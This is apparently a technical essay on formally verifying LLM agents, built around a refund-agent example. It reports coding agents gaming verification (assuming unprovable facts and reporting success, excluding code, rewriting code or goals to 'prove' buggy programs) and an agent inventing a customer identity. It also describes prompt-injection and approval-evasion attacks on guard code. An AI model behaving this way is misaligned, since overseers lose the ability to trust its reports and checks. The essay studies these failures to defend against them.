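Automatic solvers prove most obligations. The most common are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Z3 and CVC5. An SMT solver searches for values that make the left side of an obligation true and the right side false. If it proves that none exist, the obligation holds. All the obligations for P1 are linear, meaning that they never multiply one variable by another, and algorithms exist that can settle every statement of this kind. No algorithm can settle every statement about integers in which variables are multiplied together.

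A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq (now called Rocq), handles harder statements. The user builds the proof from smaller steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Proof assistants can also automate some proofs. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) describes a generator inside Isabelle that produces proof obligations, which Isabelle's automatic methods can often prove. When they can't, other tools search for counterexamples.

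### What a failed proof means

If the programmer writes `if spent <= B` on line 9, the payment obligation fails, and a solver might return the counterexample `spent` = 500, `r` = 1 for a budget of 500. The agent can reach that state, so the program really is wrong.

The next program is correct, but the same invariant fails. It keeps the remaining budget in a variable `left`, which starts at B:

```
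 9      if r <= left:
10          pay(r)
11          spent := spent + r;  left := left - r
```

A solver can return the counterexample `spent` = 500 and `left` = 100, where the agent would pay another 100. The agent never reaches that state, but the invariant "`spent` lies between 0 and B" is too weak to exclude it. Adding `spent + left = B` and `left >= 0` to the invariant repairs the proof, because a payment moves `r` from `left` to `spent` and the test keeps `left` from going below 0.

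Sometimes a solver fails to prove an obligation that is true. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes two such cases in cryptographic code, one of them a fact about rearranging an 8 × 8 block of bits. Isabelle checked proofs of both. Philipp's instructions for coding agents also treat missing contracts and missing statements of what code leaves unchanged as separate problems, because each needs a different repair.

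A failed proof shows that the search did not find a proof, but it may reveal nothing about the program, as Lahiri (2026) argues in *Neuro-Formal Verification*. Showing that the program is wrong requires a separate proof. For the refund agent, one would fix the input as six approved requests for 100 each and prove that `spent` ends at 600.

Testing a proposed invariant before trying to prove it can save much of this work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) includes such a test in its ten-step workflow, in which the coding agent Claude Code writes both the program and the proof.

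### An agent with beliefs and goals

In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), Jensen applied the method to GOAL, a language in which an agent has a list of beliefs, a list of goals, and actions it may take when certain beliefs and goals hold. Jensen formalised an older pen-and-paper framework for GOAL in about 2,400 lines of Isabelle.

The most useful result reduces statements about infinite runs to statements about single actions. A condition φ, once true, remains true forever exactly when `{φ} b {φ}` holds for every action `b`. The budget proof above has the same form. To prove progress from φ to ψ, it is enough to show that every action either preserves φ or brings about ψ, and that at least one action always brings about ψ. This also requires a fairness assumption that the agent keeps returning to every action, since otherwise it might never try the one that brings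 about ψ.

Jensen's example is an agent that fetches a block in five steps: it goes to a room, goes to the block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. Jensen proved each step separately, then chained the proofs to show that from its starting state the agent eventually believes it has collected the block. This took about 1,100 lines, even though the agent never has more than one action available. A model checker could check such an agent almost instantly, so the example mainly tests the framework, whose general theorems apply to larger agents.

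The framework covers one agent at a time and uses propositional logic, which has no numbers, so it can't express a budget as a variable. It also assumes that only the agent changes its beliefs and goals and that each action has one fixed outcome, so picking up a block, for example, never fails. The example is a simplified version of real GOAL code, and Jensen did not prove that the translation is faithful. An outside paper, *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022), says the Isabelle work provides high confidence but covers only a subset of GOAL programs.

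Before proving anything about the agent, Jensen had to show that the descriptions of its actions don't contradict each other. This step is worth copying because contradictory assumptions allow vacuous proofs.

### Aircraft in continuous time

An agent that steers a vehicle deals with positions that change continuously. In *Formal Methods Applied to Safety-Critical Systems*, a talk on NASA's work, Goodloe explains that engineers can't simply abstract away this continuous change, and that interactive theorem proving is often the only formal tool they can use.

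ACAS X, a system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is meant to keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. It picks its advice from a table of scores that divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions. Verifying ACAS X directly would mean considering at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021).

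Researchers worked out a safe region for each kind of advice: a set of positions and speeds from which following the advice prevents a collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. Adding the five seconds that the ACAS X specification allows for the pilot to react gives 10.6 seconds. The advice is safe if the two aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally for that long.

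The proofs do this with symbols instead of the numbers, for all speeds and accelerations that meet the stated conditions. The safe region serves as the loop invariant. The system may issue advice only if the region for that advice contains the current situation, and the motion that follows must then be collision-free however long it lasts.

Cleaveland and colleagues allow the other aircraft, the intruder, to manoeuvre, whereas earlier proofs assumed that it flies in a straight line. They treat the encounter as a game in which each pilot chooses an acceleration independently, and use the prover KeYmaera X to show that the pilot avoiding the intruder always has a move that prevents a collision. They limit how hard the intruder can accelerate, because no strategy would let a pilot escape a more agile aircraft that is trying to collide with them.

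The theorem is about the regions and does not verify the table itself, so it gives no assurance if the table produces advice outside its safe region. Checking for this in flight requires a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly, but *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out that the formula in the original proof ranges over all future times and is too slow. A further proof connects it to a faster, explicit formula, and the safety of the faster version then follows easily.

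NASA researchers divided their work in a similar way for software that keeps aircraft apart. As Goodloe describes, they proved once that any algorithm meeting a certain criterion is safe. Each new algorithm then needs only a proof that it meets the criterion, and two airlines can use different algorithms.

### VeriGuard: a language model writes the policy

The agents discussed so far had readable rules. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses theorem proving to verify the guard code around a language model, and a language model writes that code.

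The user states a rule in plain English. The model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with its preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most likely reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the function until they pass. Finally, the verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its postconditions whenever the preconditions hold. If it reports an error, the system sends the error back to the model for another attempt. Once the agent is running, the function checks each action before the agent carries it out.

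The team tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document that the agent reads. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about half the time with three of the four models tested and 64% of the time with GPT-4.1. VeriGuard stopped every attack, but so did a simpler defence in which a language model judges each action directly. Agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler defence: 67% against 52% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 85% against 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.

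The proofs may have contributed little to this. When the team added the components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the formal verification step. The benchmark may contain no attack that exploits the kind of rare coding error a proof rules out. How the system enforced the policy also mattered a great deal. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending tool call as well reduced this to roughly zero without reducing the number of completed tasks.

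The proof leaves two weak points. The model writes the postconditions, so Miculicich and colleagues say the user must check them by hand. At run time, a language model also reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. If a policy allows refunds above 50 only when `approved` is true, and a customer writes "your manager has already approved this", the model could fill in `approved = true`. The verified function would then correctly allow a payment that nobody approved. In the refund agent, `approved` comes straight from `ask_human` and the guard code tests the same `r` that it pays, so the customer's wording can't affect either.

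Nagini is also restrictive. Lahiri tried it in its default configuration on 206 short Python programs. It rejected 83% of them and proved none.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) models a language-model agent's whole workflow in Lean, where developers can check it under stated assumptions before deployment. But it relies partly on a language model to identify which step went wrong in an actual run.

### How AI changed the cost of proofs

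For decades the main obstacle to theorem proving was the labour it required. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists eight systems from 2019 to 2026 that generate Coq proofs automatically. The systems proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted.

Language models improved first on easier tasks, such as restoring the invariants and other hints removed from the Dafny programs in DafnyBench. The best score on that benchmark rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% in a 2025 re-evaluation, according to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Results varied widely between languages. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 wrote verified code for 76% of 157 tasks in Dafny but 31% in Verus, a verifier for Rust.

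The results from 2026 are much stronger. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs from the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and gave the lemmas to Claude Opus 4.7, running in an ordinary coding tool with no built-in proof strategy. A single lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days to prove. Coq checked each attempt and returned the failing step and the remaining goal, and the model could retry up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes each, and 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 318 theorems in another library, where earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

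The original Iris proofs are public and may have been in the model's training data, although its proofs differed from the published ones except for trivial one-line proofs. A fairer test used 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. The model proved all of those too, though it may have drawn on related Coq proofs from its training data.

Philipp reports that coding agents wrote and verified a collection of security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada, and that the verifier discharged 49,280 proof obligations. For one encryption scheme, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write comparable code and prove it free of run-time errors such as overflow. With agents, it took about six hours of human supervision. This reduced human labour by a factor of 40, or about 20 counting review and the time spent preparing instructions for the agents. The figure comes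 from a single comparison. For most of the collection, the proofs rule out run-time errors but do not show that the code computes the right thing.

Verifying a whole project is harder than proving separate lemmas. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects with fixed specifications and asked for both the code and the proofs. In August 2026 the best agent completed 27 of them, and ten were not completed by any agent tested. The failures were concentrated on invariants that span several modules. Agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of building up shared lemmas, and rewriting one function often broke proofs elsewhere. On easier projects, writing their own code helped agents because they could choose a simpler algorithm that was easier to verify.

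Research on proving individual lemmas has shifted towards reducing cost. *RAIN* (2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents already do very well on a sample of Coq theorems from software projects, and presents a specialised agent that costs less. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a method that cuts the cost of Lean proofs by up to 30.9% on problems that rival systems also solve.

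### The property still has to come from somewhere

In nearly all of these results, people supplied the statements to prove or at least reviewed them, but even careful people make mistakes. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand, but later found several errors when they let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it.

Philipp's collection includes an error that a proof missed. An agent writing software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The verifier still proved every obligation, because none of them described the formula. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with another implementation.

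An agent that has to produce a proof can also make verification succeed without proving the intended property. In an early version of one module, Philipp's agent told the verifier to assume the facts that it couldn't prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from verification instead. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) assumes that agents may do such things, including weakening a specification until it is trivial, and its guarantees depend partly on human review of the specifications.

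Lahiri asked an agent to translate 206 Python programs into Dafny and prove a property of each, without further restrictions. The programs came in pairs, one correct and one buggy, with the same property for both. The agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the false proofs it had rewritten the code, in 35% it had restated the goal, and in the rest it had relied on an explicit assumption.

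Lahiri's remedy is to freeze the translation of the program and its preconditions before the agent sees the property. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this method reached a verdict on 128 programs and was right on 118 of them, or 92%. Most of the remaining errors came from preconditions that were missing or too strict. In one case, the property required a function to return the maximum of a list, but the buggy program returned the maximum plus one. To define "maximum" for the prover, the agent copied the program's loop, which put the bug into the specification.

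A shop that has an agent prove P1 and P2 can guard against this by keeping the properties in a file the agent can't edit and checking them against programs known to be faulty. The proof of P1 should fail on the program with the slip on line 9, and the proof of P2 should fail on the version that asks the human only once. If an agent proves either property without changing the faulty code, the error is in the property or the assumptions.

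## Choosing between the methods and combining them

Aircraft engineers had to choose between these methods long before agent developers did. In 2014 Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to one dual-channel flight guidance system. Such a system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and computes the pitch and roll commands to correct the difference. NASA's Langley Research Center had commissioned the study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, in 2012.

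DO-333 is a supplement to DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that replaced the DO-178B used at Airbus. DO-178C lists objectives for which a developer must produce evidence, and DO-333 explains how formal analysis can provide some of that evidence. Cofer and Miller used the three methods to meet different verification objectives. They meant to illustrate a realistic project and did not attempt a complete certification. Their study is therefore good evidence that the methods can be used in the same project, but it does not show which is best.

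The supplement covers the same three methods. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, John Rushby's 1993 guidance for the US Federal Aviation Administration concentrated on deductive proof, and the other two methods became attractive later, as automation improved and computers became faster.

A developer who uses several methods has to trust several tools. After the 2014 study, NASA funded a second project on how to qualify such tools, which means showing a regulator that their output is reliable. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* describes a simulated qualification of one model checker, Kind 2. Wagner and Cofer also studied an alternative in which the model checker writes out a proof of its answer and a separate program checks the proof. The developer could then qualify the proof checker instead of the model checker.

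### The methods compared

All three methods can prove P1, the refund agent's budget limit, but each needs different help and fails in a different way.

| | Model checking | Abstract interpretation | Theorem proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "yes" means | No run of the model breaks the property. After a bounded search, no run up to the bound does. | No run of the code breaks the property, if the analyser is sound for the language. | The property follows from the code and the stated assumptions. |
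| What "no" means | Some run of the model breaks the property. Replaying it shows whether the program does too. | The program may break the property, or the alarm may be false. | The tool found no proof. The program, the invariant or the solver may be at fault. |
| Properties suited | Order of events, eventual replies | Numeric ranges, run-time errors, which tools the code can call | Rules that must hold for every budget or any number of agents |
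| Human work | Building a small model or restricting the environment | Investigating alarms and refining the analysis | Writing contracts and invariants, or reviewing those a language model wrote |
| Growth of cost | Can multiply with each added variable or agent | Modest for intervals, steep for general linear inequalities | Depends on how hard the invariants are, and little on the number of states |
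| Typical failure | Runs out of time or memory | Raises too many false alarms | Gets stuck on a true statement |

With coding agents, writing a proof takes much less work than it did in 2014, so even a small team can reasonably try a prover first on a small piece of guard code.

### Which method to try first

Model checking is a good first choice for a rule about the order of events. P2, the rule that a human must approve large payments, needed only 20 states once the model left out exact amounts. If the search finds a violation, it gives the developer a run to replay. The small model is not enough if the rule also compares data, for example by requiring the agent to pay exactly the amount the human approved. A prover with a ghost variable for the approved amount can handle that version.

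For a numeric limit, abstract interpretation using intervals is a good first step because it needs no invariant from the developer. If it raises an alarm, the developer can run a bounded search for a real violation. If the search finds nothing, the analysis has probably lost a relation between variables. The developer can then rewrite the test or give the relation to a prover.

Showing that a rule holds for any number of agents usually requires theorem proving. Suppose the shop gives each refund agent its own budget of 100 and wants total payments to stay within 500. The rule first fails with six agents, so a search with three finds no violation. Some restricted kinds of system have a known number of agents beyond which no new violation can appear, but a developer who relies on that number needs a proof that the system is of that kind.

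A small search is still a good way to start, because many faults appear with only two agents. The race described earlier, in which two agents both passed the budget test before either paid, is one of them. To remove it, each agent can reserve the money before paying, in a single step that no other agent can interrupt:

```
 9      in one step:  if reserved + r > B, refuse the request
                      otherwise reserved := reserved + r
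10      pay(r)
```

The proof uses two ghost variables. `paid` is the total that all agents have paid, and `waiting` is the total they have reserved but not yet paid. The invariant is `reserved = paid + waiting`, `waiting >= 0` and `reserved <= B`. A reservation adds `r` to both `reserved` and `waiting`, and the test keeps `reserved` within B. A payment moves `r` from `waiting` to `paid`. Both steps preserve the invariant whichever agent takes them, so `paid` never exceeds B, however many agents there are.

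Model checking is enough for an agent that runs forever if the program has finitely many states, or if the property doesn't depend on the variables that grow without bound and the model can leave them out. Otherwise, proving the property requires an invariant, which an analyser may find by widening or a person may supply to a prover.

A technique called k-induction can also turn a bounded search into a proof about endless runs. The tool first checks that no run breaks the property in its first k steps. It then checks whether k consecutive steps that satisfy the property, starting from any state, can be followed by one that breaks it. If neither check finds a violation, the property holds at every step of every run. If each request counts as one step, k = 1 is enough to prove P1 for the original refund agent, because the test on line 9 keeps the next total within 500 whatever happened before.

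### Passing results between methods

K-induction fails on the version of the refund agent that stores the remaining budget in `left`. The second check may start from a state the agent never reaches, such as `spent` = 500 and `left` = 100. From there the human can refuse any number of large requests, which changes neither value, and then the agent can pay 40, bringing the total to 540. Increasing k doesn't help because the tool can always add another refusal.

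Abstract interpretation can supply the missing facts. An analyser that tracks linear inequalities, with 0 among its widening thresholds, finds that `spent + left = 500` and that `left` is never negative. These facts exclude the impossible starting state, and the induction then succeeds with k = 1. A solver can recheck both facts before using them, so a mistake in the analyser leads to a failed proof rather than a false one.

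Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built a framework that translates commercial design models into the input languages of several model checkers and theorem provers. Engineers can try more than one tool without describing the system again for each. However, the translator becomes part of the trusted base, and an error in it could affect every result.

Combining proofs about separate components takes care when each proof assumes something about the other component. Suppose the refund agent asks an approving agent for permission, and the approving agent first asks the refund agent for the customer's details. One proof shows that the refund agent eventually answers if the approving agent does, and the other shows that the approving agent eventually answers if the refund agent does. Both proofs are correct, but the agents may wait for each other forever.

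Proofs of safety properties can avoid this circularity if they proceed one step at a time. Each agent then relies only on what the other has done so far, and the first violation has to come from one of them. Proving that a reply eventually arrives requires showing that one of the agents can answer without waiting for the other. A model checker can show this by searching a combined model of the two agents, if that model is small enough.

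### A three-layer check for agent skills

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes combining the methods to verify agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that a language-model agent can load for a particular kind of task. The proposal starts from a manifest, a file listing the capabilities a skill may use, such as network access, reading files or making payments. The aim is to prove that the skill stays within this list. Metere's consultancy distributes enclawed, an open-source framework that implements the proposal.

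The proposal treats the scripts and the language model separately because they can affect the world in different ways. An analyser can read a script's code. The model may request anything, so the proof treats it as an adversary and relies on the runtime, the program that receives the model's requests and carries them out.

Each layer uses a different technique:

1. A static analysis works out which effects each script could have and compares them with the manifest.
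2. The runtime sends every request from the model through one function, whose type permits only calls that use a capability on the manifest.
3. A bounded search looks for a sequence of calls after which something in the world has changed but the audit log contains no matching approved call.

In Metere's example, a skill downloads a web page, stores it in a cache folder and summarises it. The static analysis finds that the script writes to the cache, a capability the manifest doesn't list. The developer can either add it to the manifest or change the script. This check is useful because a script can easily acquire a new effect while the manifest stays the same. Metere reports that the third layer was the slowest, at a few seconds per skill. The evidence for the system is this example, a demonstration skill and 53 unit tests, so it's unclear how many real skills would pass or how many false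 alarms the system would raise.

### How many call sequences there are

For the bounded search, Metere considers skills with up to ten capabilities and sequences of up to eight calls. With ten capabilities, each call either uses one of them or falls outside the manifest, so there are 11⁸ = 214,358,881 possible sequences of eight calls, which Metere gives as about 2.1 × 10⁸. Checking them all at a million sequences per second takes about three and a half minutes.

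The worked example uses a bound of 100 calls because the runtime typically buffers that many between checks of its audit log. With ten capabilities, this bound gives 11¹⁰⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰⁴, sequences. Even the three capabilities in the example give 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. An SMT solver such as Z3 can sometimes settle a question of this size in seconds because it reasons about a formula instead of listing the sequences. But the software as distributed contains no such solver and enumerates the sequences one by one, so it could not finish the example's 100-call search.

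A search with a shorter bound can miss violations. If the search stops at eight calls and the runtime checks its log after 100 calls, only the runtime check can detect a violation that first appears at the ninth call. That check is monitoring, which happens after activation.

The search may also reveal little about the particular skill. The software identifies each search by a hash of only the declared capabilities and the bound, which suggests that two skills with the same manifest get the same search even if their scripts differ. In that case the layer mainly tests the runtime's gate and log. If the gate's decision on each call also doesn't depend on earlier calls, single-call sequences may be enough to reveal every fault. Longer sequences matter when the gate keeps a running total, as the refund agent does.

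### Can a tool compute a script's exact effects?

No algorithm can compute the exact set of effects for every script in a mainstream scripting language. By Rice's theorem, none can even decide for every script whether it ever opens a network connection. The set need not be finite either, since a script that saves a file under a name chosen by the user can write to an unlimited number of paths. Metere writes that the set is finite and computable for these languages and that existing analysers already produce it, but this is false for the exact set.

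The claim is defensible if "the set of effects" means any set that includes all the real ones. An analyser can always produce such a set, because "every effect" qualifies. Metere's detailed method computes such an over-approximation, with summaries such as "any file in the cache folder". An over-approximation is enough for a proof, but the analyser will sometimes reject a script that stays within its manifest.

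### Are common code scanners sound?

Metere suggests adapting three existing tools, Semgrep, CodeQL and Pyright, for the static analysis, and describes them as abstract-interpretation engines. The proof for this layer assumes that the analyser misses no effect, and using an established scanner doesn't justify that assumption. Pyright, for example, is a type checker, and a correctly typed Python program can still delete files.

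The distributed software uses neither these tools nor abstract interpretation by default. It searches the scripts for text patterns. The following Python code shows how a pattern can miss an effect:

```
f = getattr(os, "re" + "move")
f(path)
```

This deletes a file, but a pattern for `os.remove` doesn't match it. When Metere's software finds certain constructs in a script, it assumes the script may have any effect. The paper lists `eval`, `exec`, `new Function` and dynamic imports, but not `getattr`.

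Library functions can also do more than their names suggest. The analysis of the web-page skill reports that the script contacts only hosts under `example.com`. The script uses Python's `requests` library, which normally follows redirects, so a server at `example.com` could send the script to a host outside that domain. Unless the script turns redirects off or the analyser accounts for them, the reported set of hosts is too small.

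A safer analyser accepts only constructs and library calls whose effects it knows, and assumes that anything else could have any effect. It would reject many ordinary scripts, so authors would have to write in a restricted part of the language. Running the scripts in a sandbox adds protection if the analyser is wrong. The second layer doesn't provide this protection, because a running script can contact the network without going through the function that checks the model's requests.

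### Typed calls and the combined guarantee

The second layer uses refinement types, which attach a condition to an ordinary type, such as "an integer between 0 and 255". Here the condition is that the manifest includes the call's capability. Metere says that calls outside the manifest become compile-time errors, but the compiler cannot know in advance which calls the model will choose while the agent is running. The type checker can make the programmer test each call before carrying it out, and prove that no path in the runtime skips the test. In the released software, this layer is an ordinary guard function that raises an error at run time when it receives an undeclared call. It can be effective if every call goes through it.

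Metere also calculates that an attacker can leak at most log₂(n + 1) bits per call when the manifest has n capabilities, or about 3.5 bits for ten. This bound counts only the choice of capability. A permitted web request also contains an address, and 100 characters chosen freely from 64 symbols can carry 600 bits, enough for a whole password.

The theorem that combines the layers also has a gap. Metere defines a session's record to include every call the model requests, even those the runtime refuses. Every capability in the record must be on the manifest. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes the model request a payment, and the runtime refuses because the manifest doesn't include payments. The skill has broken the rule as defined, even though no money moved. The definition should instead count only the actions that the runtime or the scripts carry out.

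Even with this repair, a skill can do a lot of harm while staying within its manifest. Metere notes that the model may reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, which uses no capability. The world may change between an action's approval and its execution, and somebody may trick or force a human into approving a harmful call.

For the refund agent, the property itself is too weak, because a refund skill has to list `pay` among its capabilities and then stays within its manifest however much it pays. The proof therefore doesn't establish P1. It could even make P2 less likely to hold, because once a skill reaches Metere's highest verification level, the runtime no longer requires human approval for irreversible actions that the manifest permits. A skill that had passed all three layers could pay a refund of 90 without approval.

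The shop can fix this by moving the approval step and the budget test into the payment tool, so that every call to `pay` goes through lines 5 to 11 of the original listing. The earlier proofs of P1 and P2 then apply to each payment made through the tool. A sound containment check can rule out other ways for the skill to pay, such as sending a request directly to the bank, but only if the manifest restricts the skill's network access to particular hosts.

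## When a trained model makes the decisions

Suppose the shop now has a language model read each customer's message and propose the refund. The model's parameters are frozen, and the shop has to decide what it can still prove about the agent. It can prove that the guard code works whatever the model outputs. It can analyse the model's arithmetic, if the model is small. Or it can estimate how often the model makes each choice and calculate the probability of a bad run.

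### Guard code that works for every output

The only part of the listing that changes is line 3:

```
 3      r := model(message)
 3a     if r is not a whole number from 1 to 100:
 3b         reply "no" and go to the next request
```

A verifier treats the call to `model` as a command that puts an arbitrary value in `r`. After line 3a, `r` can be any whole number from 1 to 100, which is what the earlier proofs assumed about the customers' requests. The model checker still explores 100 steps out of *read*, and the prover's obligations stay the same. P1, the budget limit, and P2, the rule about human approval, therefore hold for any model the shop plugs in, even one that a customer has manipulated with a message. The model's size makes no difference because the proof doesn't depend on its internals. P3, the promise of a reply, also requires the model to always return an answer, which a time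 limit on the call ensures.

The range check is easy to leave out, because a sensible model would never propose a negative refund. Suppose it is missing, and the payment tool ignores amounts below 1 without reporting an error:

| The model proposes | The tool pays | `spent` | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, ten times | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| −50 | nothing | 450 | 500 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 550 |

The last two rows can repeat forever, and each repetition costs the shop another 50. No human sees any of these requests, since none is above 50. A single proposal of −10,000 would free up 10,000 at once. P1 holds throughout. A developer can expose the fault by adding a ghost variable `paid` for the money that has left the shop and trying to prove that `spent = paid`. The proof fails without line 3a and succeeds with it.

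Line 3a also has to reject values that aren't ordinary numbers. Many languages have a value called NaN ("not a number"), and comparing it with any number using `<=` or `>` gives false. The test on line 9 happens to refuse NaN, because `spent + r <= 500` is false. But if the programmer had written "refuse if `spent + r > 500`, otherwise pay", NaN would get through, `spent` would become NaN, and the budget test would never refuse anything again.

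A range check doesn't stop a model from splitting payments. If a customer claims 150, the model can propose three refunds of 50. Each is small enough to need no approval, so P2 holds, but the customer receives 150 without a human reviewing the claim. The model could give away the whole budget this way in ten payments. The proof is correct, but P2 only limits single payments, and the shop wanted to limit the total a customer can get without approval.

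The repair is to apply the limit to each order, so that the agent pays at most 50 in total on any order without approval. The guard code keeps a running total of unapproved refunds for each order and asks the human before making a refund that would take the total past 50. The proof is the same as the budget proof, with 50 in place of 500. However, the order number must come from the customer's account, not from the model, which could otherwise invent a new number for each payment.

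The guard can't check whether the goods were really damaged. And if the model writes the summary that the approver reads, the approver may approve a request based on a false account, and P2 would still hold.

### What blocking does to the agent's work

Guard code can stop a bad payment, but it can't make the model propose a good one. In the customer-service figures that Dantas and colleagues cite, guards stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed under 5% of tasks safely and correctly in most settings. These figures suggest that blocking ruins an agent's usefulness, but the study they come from, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), supports a different reading.

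The team ran two open models on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, for a total of 2,970 runs. τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service conversations with explicit rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. In the simplest version, the agent carried out whatever the model proposed. In the strictest version, a verifier that had the rules could reject any proposal and send it back with a reason. This verifier was the same language model with a different prompt. A third version had a verifier without the specific rules.

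| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Of these, safely | Completed, strict verifier | Of these, safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The percentages are shares of all tasks. Safe completion was already close to zero without blocking, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with the strict verifier. Overall completion barely changed. These models were bad at the tasks and broke the rules almost every time they succeeded, so blocking can't be the main reason for the low figure.

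The 94% figure (more precisely, 94.1%) also applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. In the same setting, almost every completed task still involved a violation, usually an invented identity. In one run, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and opened an account. Dantas and colleagues describe such inventions as a way round the blocking, but this agent had no verifier to block it. A verifier might not have helped either, because the verifier's prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The 94.1% therefore probably leaves out the most common violation.

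The verifier clearly increased computation, with agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Runs in which the verifier rejected something succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or tool errors. Success fell to 7.7% when a run had both a rejection and a tool error.

The study has other limits. Both models are small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and Sah and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would respond to rejections the same way. After three rejections in a row, the agent carried out the last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. The verifier is also a language model, so it can make mistakes that guard code proved correct can't. The team recommends replacing it with ordinary code that accepts an identifier only if it appeared earlier in the session.

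*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports much better results on the same benchmark. Its system, Agent-C, checks formal rules while the model is still generating an action, and backtracks when the text so far can't lead to a permitted action. With Agent-C, every agent followed the tool-use rules 100% of the time, including those built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Without guardrails, the average was 80.56% for closed frontier models and 37.79% for open ones. An agent could follow every rule by doing nothing, so the number of useful completions matters too. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C raised this number, because it substitutes a permitted action for the forbidden one.

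The shop can copy this idea with little work. When line 3a rejects an amount, the guard can send the model the permitted range and let it try again a fixed number of times before replying "no". The proofs of P1 and P2 don't change, because each new attempt is another arbitrary value.

### Passing ranges through a network

Guard code leaves the model's judgement unexamined. If a small network makes the judgement, a tool can analyse the network directly.

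A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and usually replaces a negative result with 0. This last step is called a ReLU. The following network has two such neurons. It takes a claim `x` between 0 and 100 and proposes a refund `y`:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, x - 50)
y  = h1 - h2
```

The shop wants to prove that `y` never exceeds 50, which would mean the network never proposes a refund that needs approval. The property is true. For claims up to 50, `h2` is 0 and `y` equals the claim. For larger claims, `y` is `x − (x − 50)`, which is 50.

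The simplest method is interval analysis, as for ordinary programs. `h1` lies between 0 and 100. `x − 50` lies between −50 and 50, so `h2` lies between 0 and 50. The analysis therefore bounds `y` between 0 − 50 = −50 and 100 − 0 = 100. It can't prove the property, because it combines `h1 = 100`, which requires a claim of 100, with `h2 = 0`, which requires a claim of 50 or less.

This loss grows with depth. For example, one layer can compute the sum and difference of two numbers `a` and `b`, and the next can recover `a` as half of (sum + difference) and `b` as half of (sum − difference), with added constants to keep the ReLUs from cutting anything off. Together, the two layers return `a` and `b` unchanged. But if `a` and `b` both start between 0 and 1, interval analysis puts the sum between 0 and 2 and the difference between −1 and 1, so the recovered `a` lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Each such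 pair of layers doubles the width of the range, so after ten pairs it is 1,024 times too wide.

Better tools keep a formula in terms of the input instead of a bare range. In the small network, `h1` is exactly `x`, since the claim is never negative. `h2` is the larger of 0 and `x − 50`, so it is at least `x − 50`. Therefore `y` is at most `x − (x − 50) = 50`, which proves the property. A tool that instead used the fact that `h2` is at least 0 would only get `y <= 100`. A big network has many thousands of such choices, and the tool searches for a combination that gives a tight bound.

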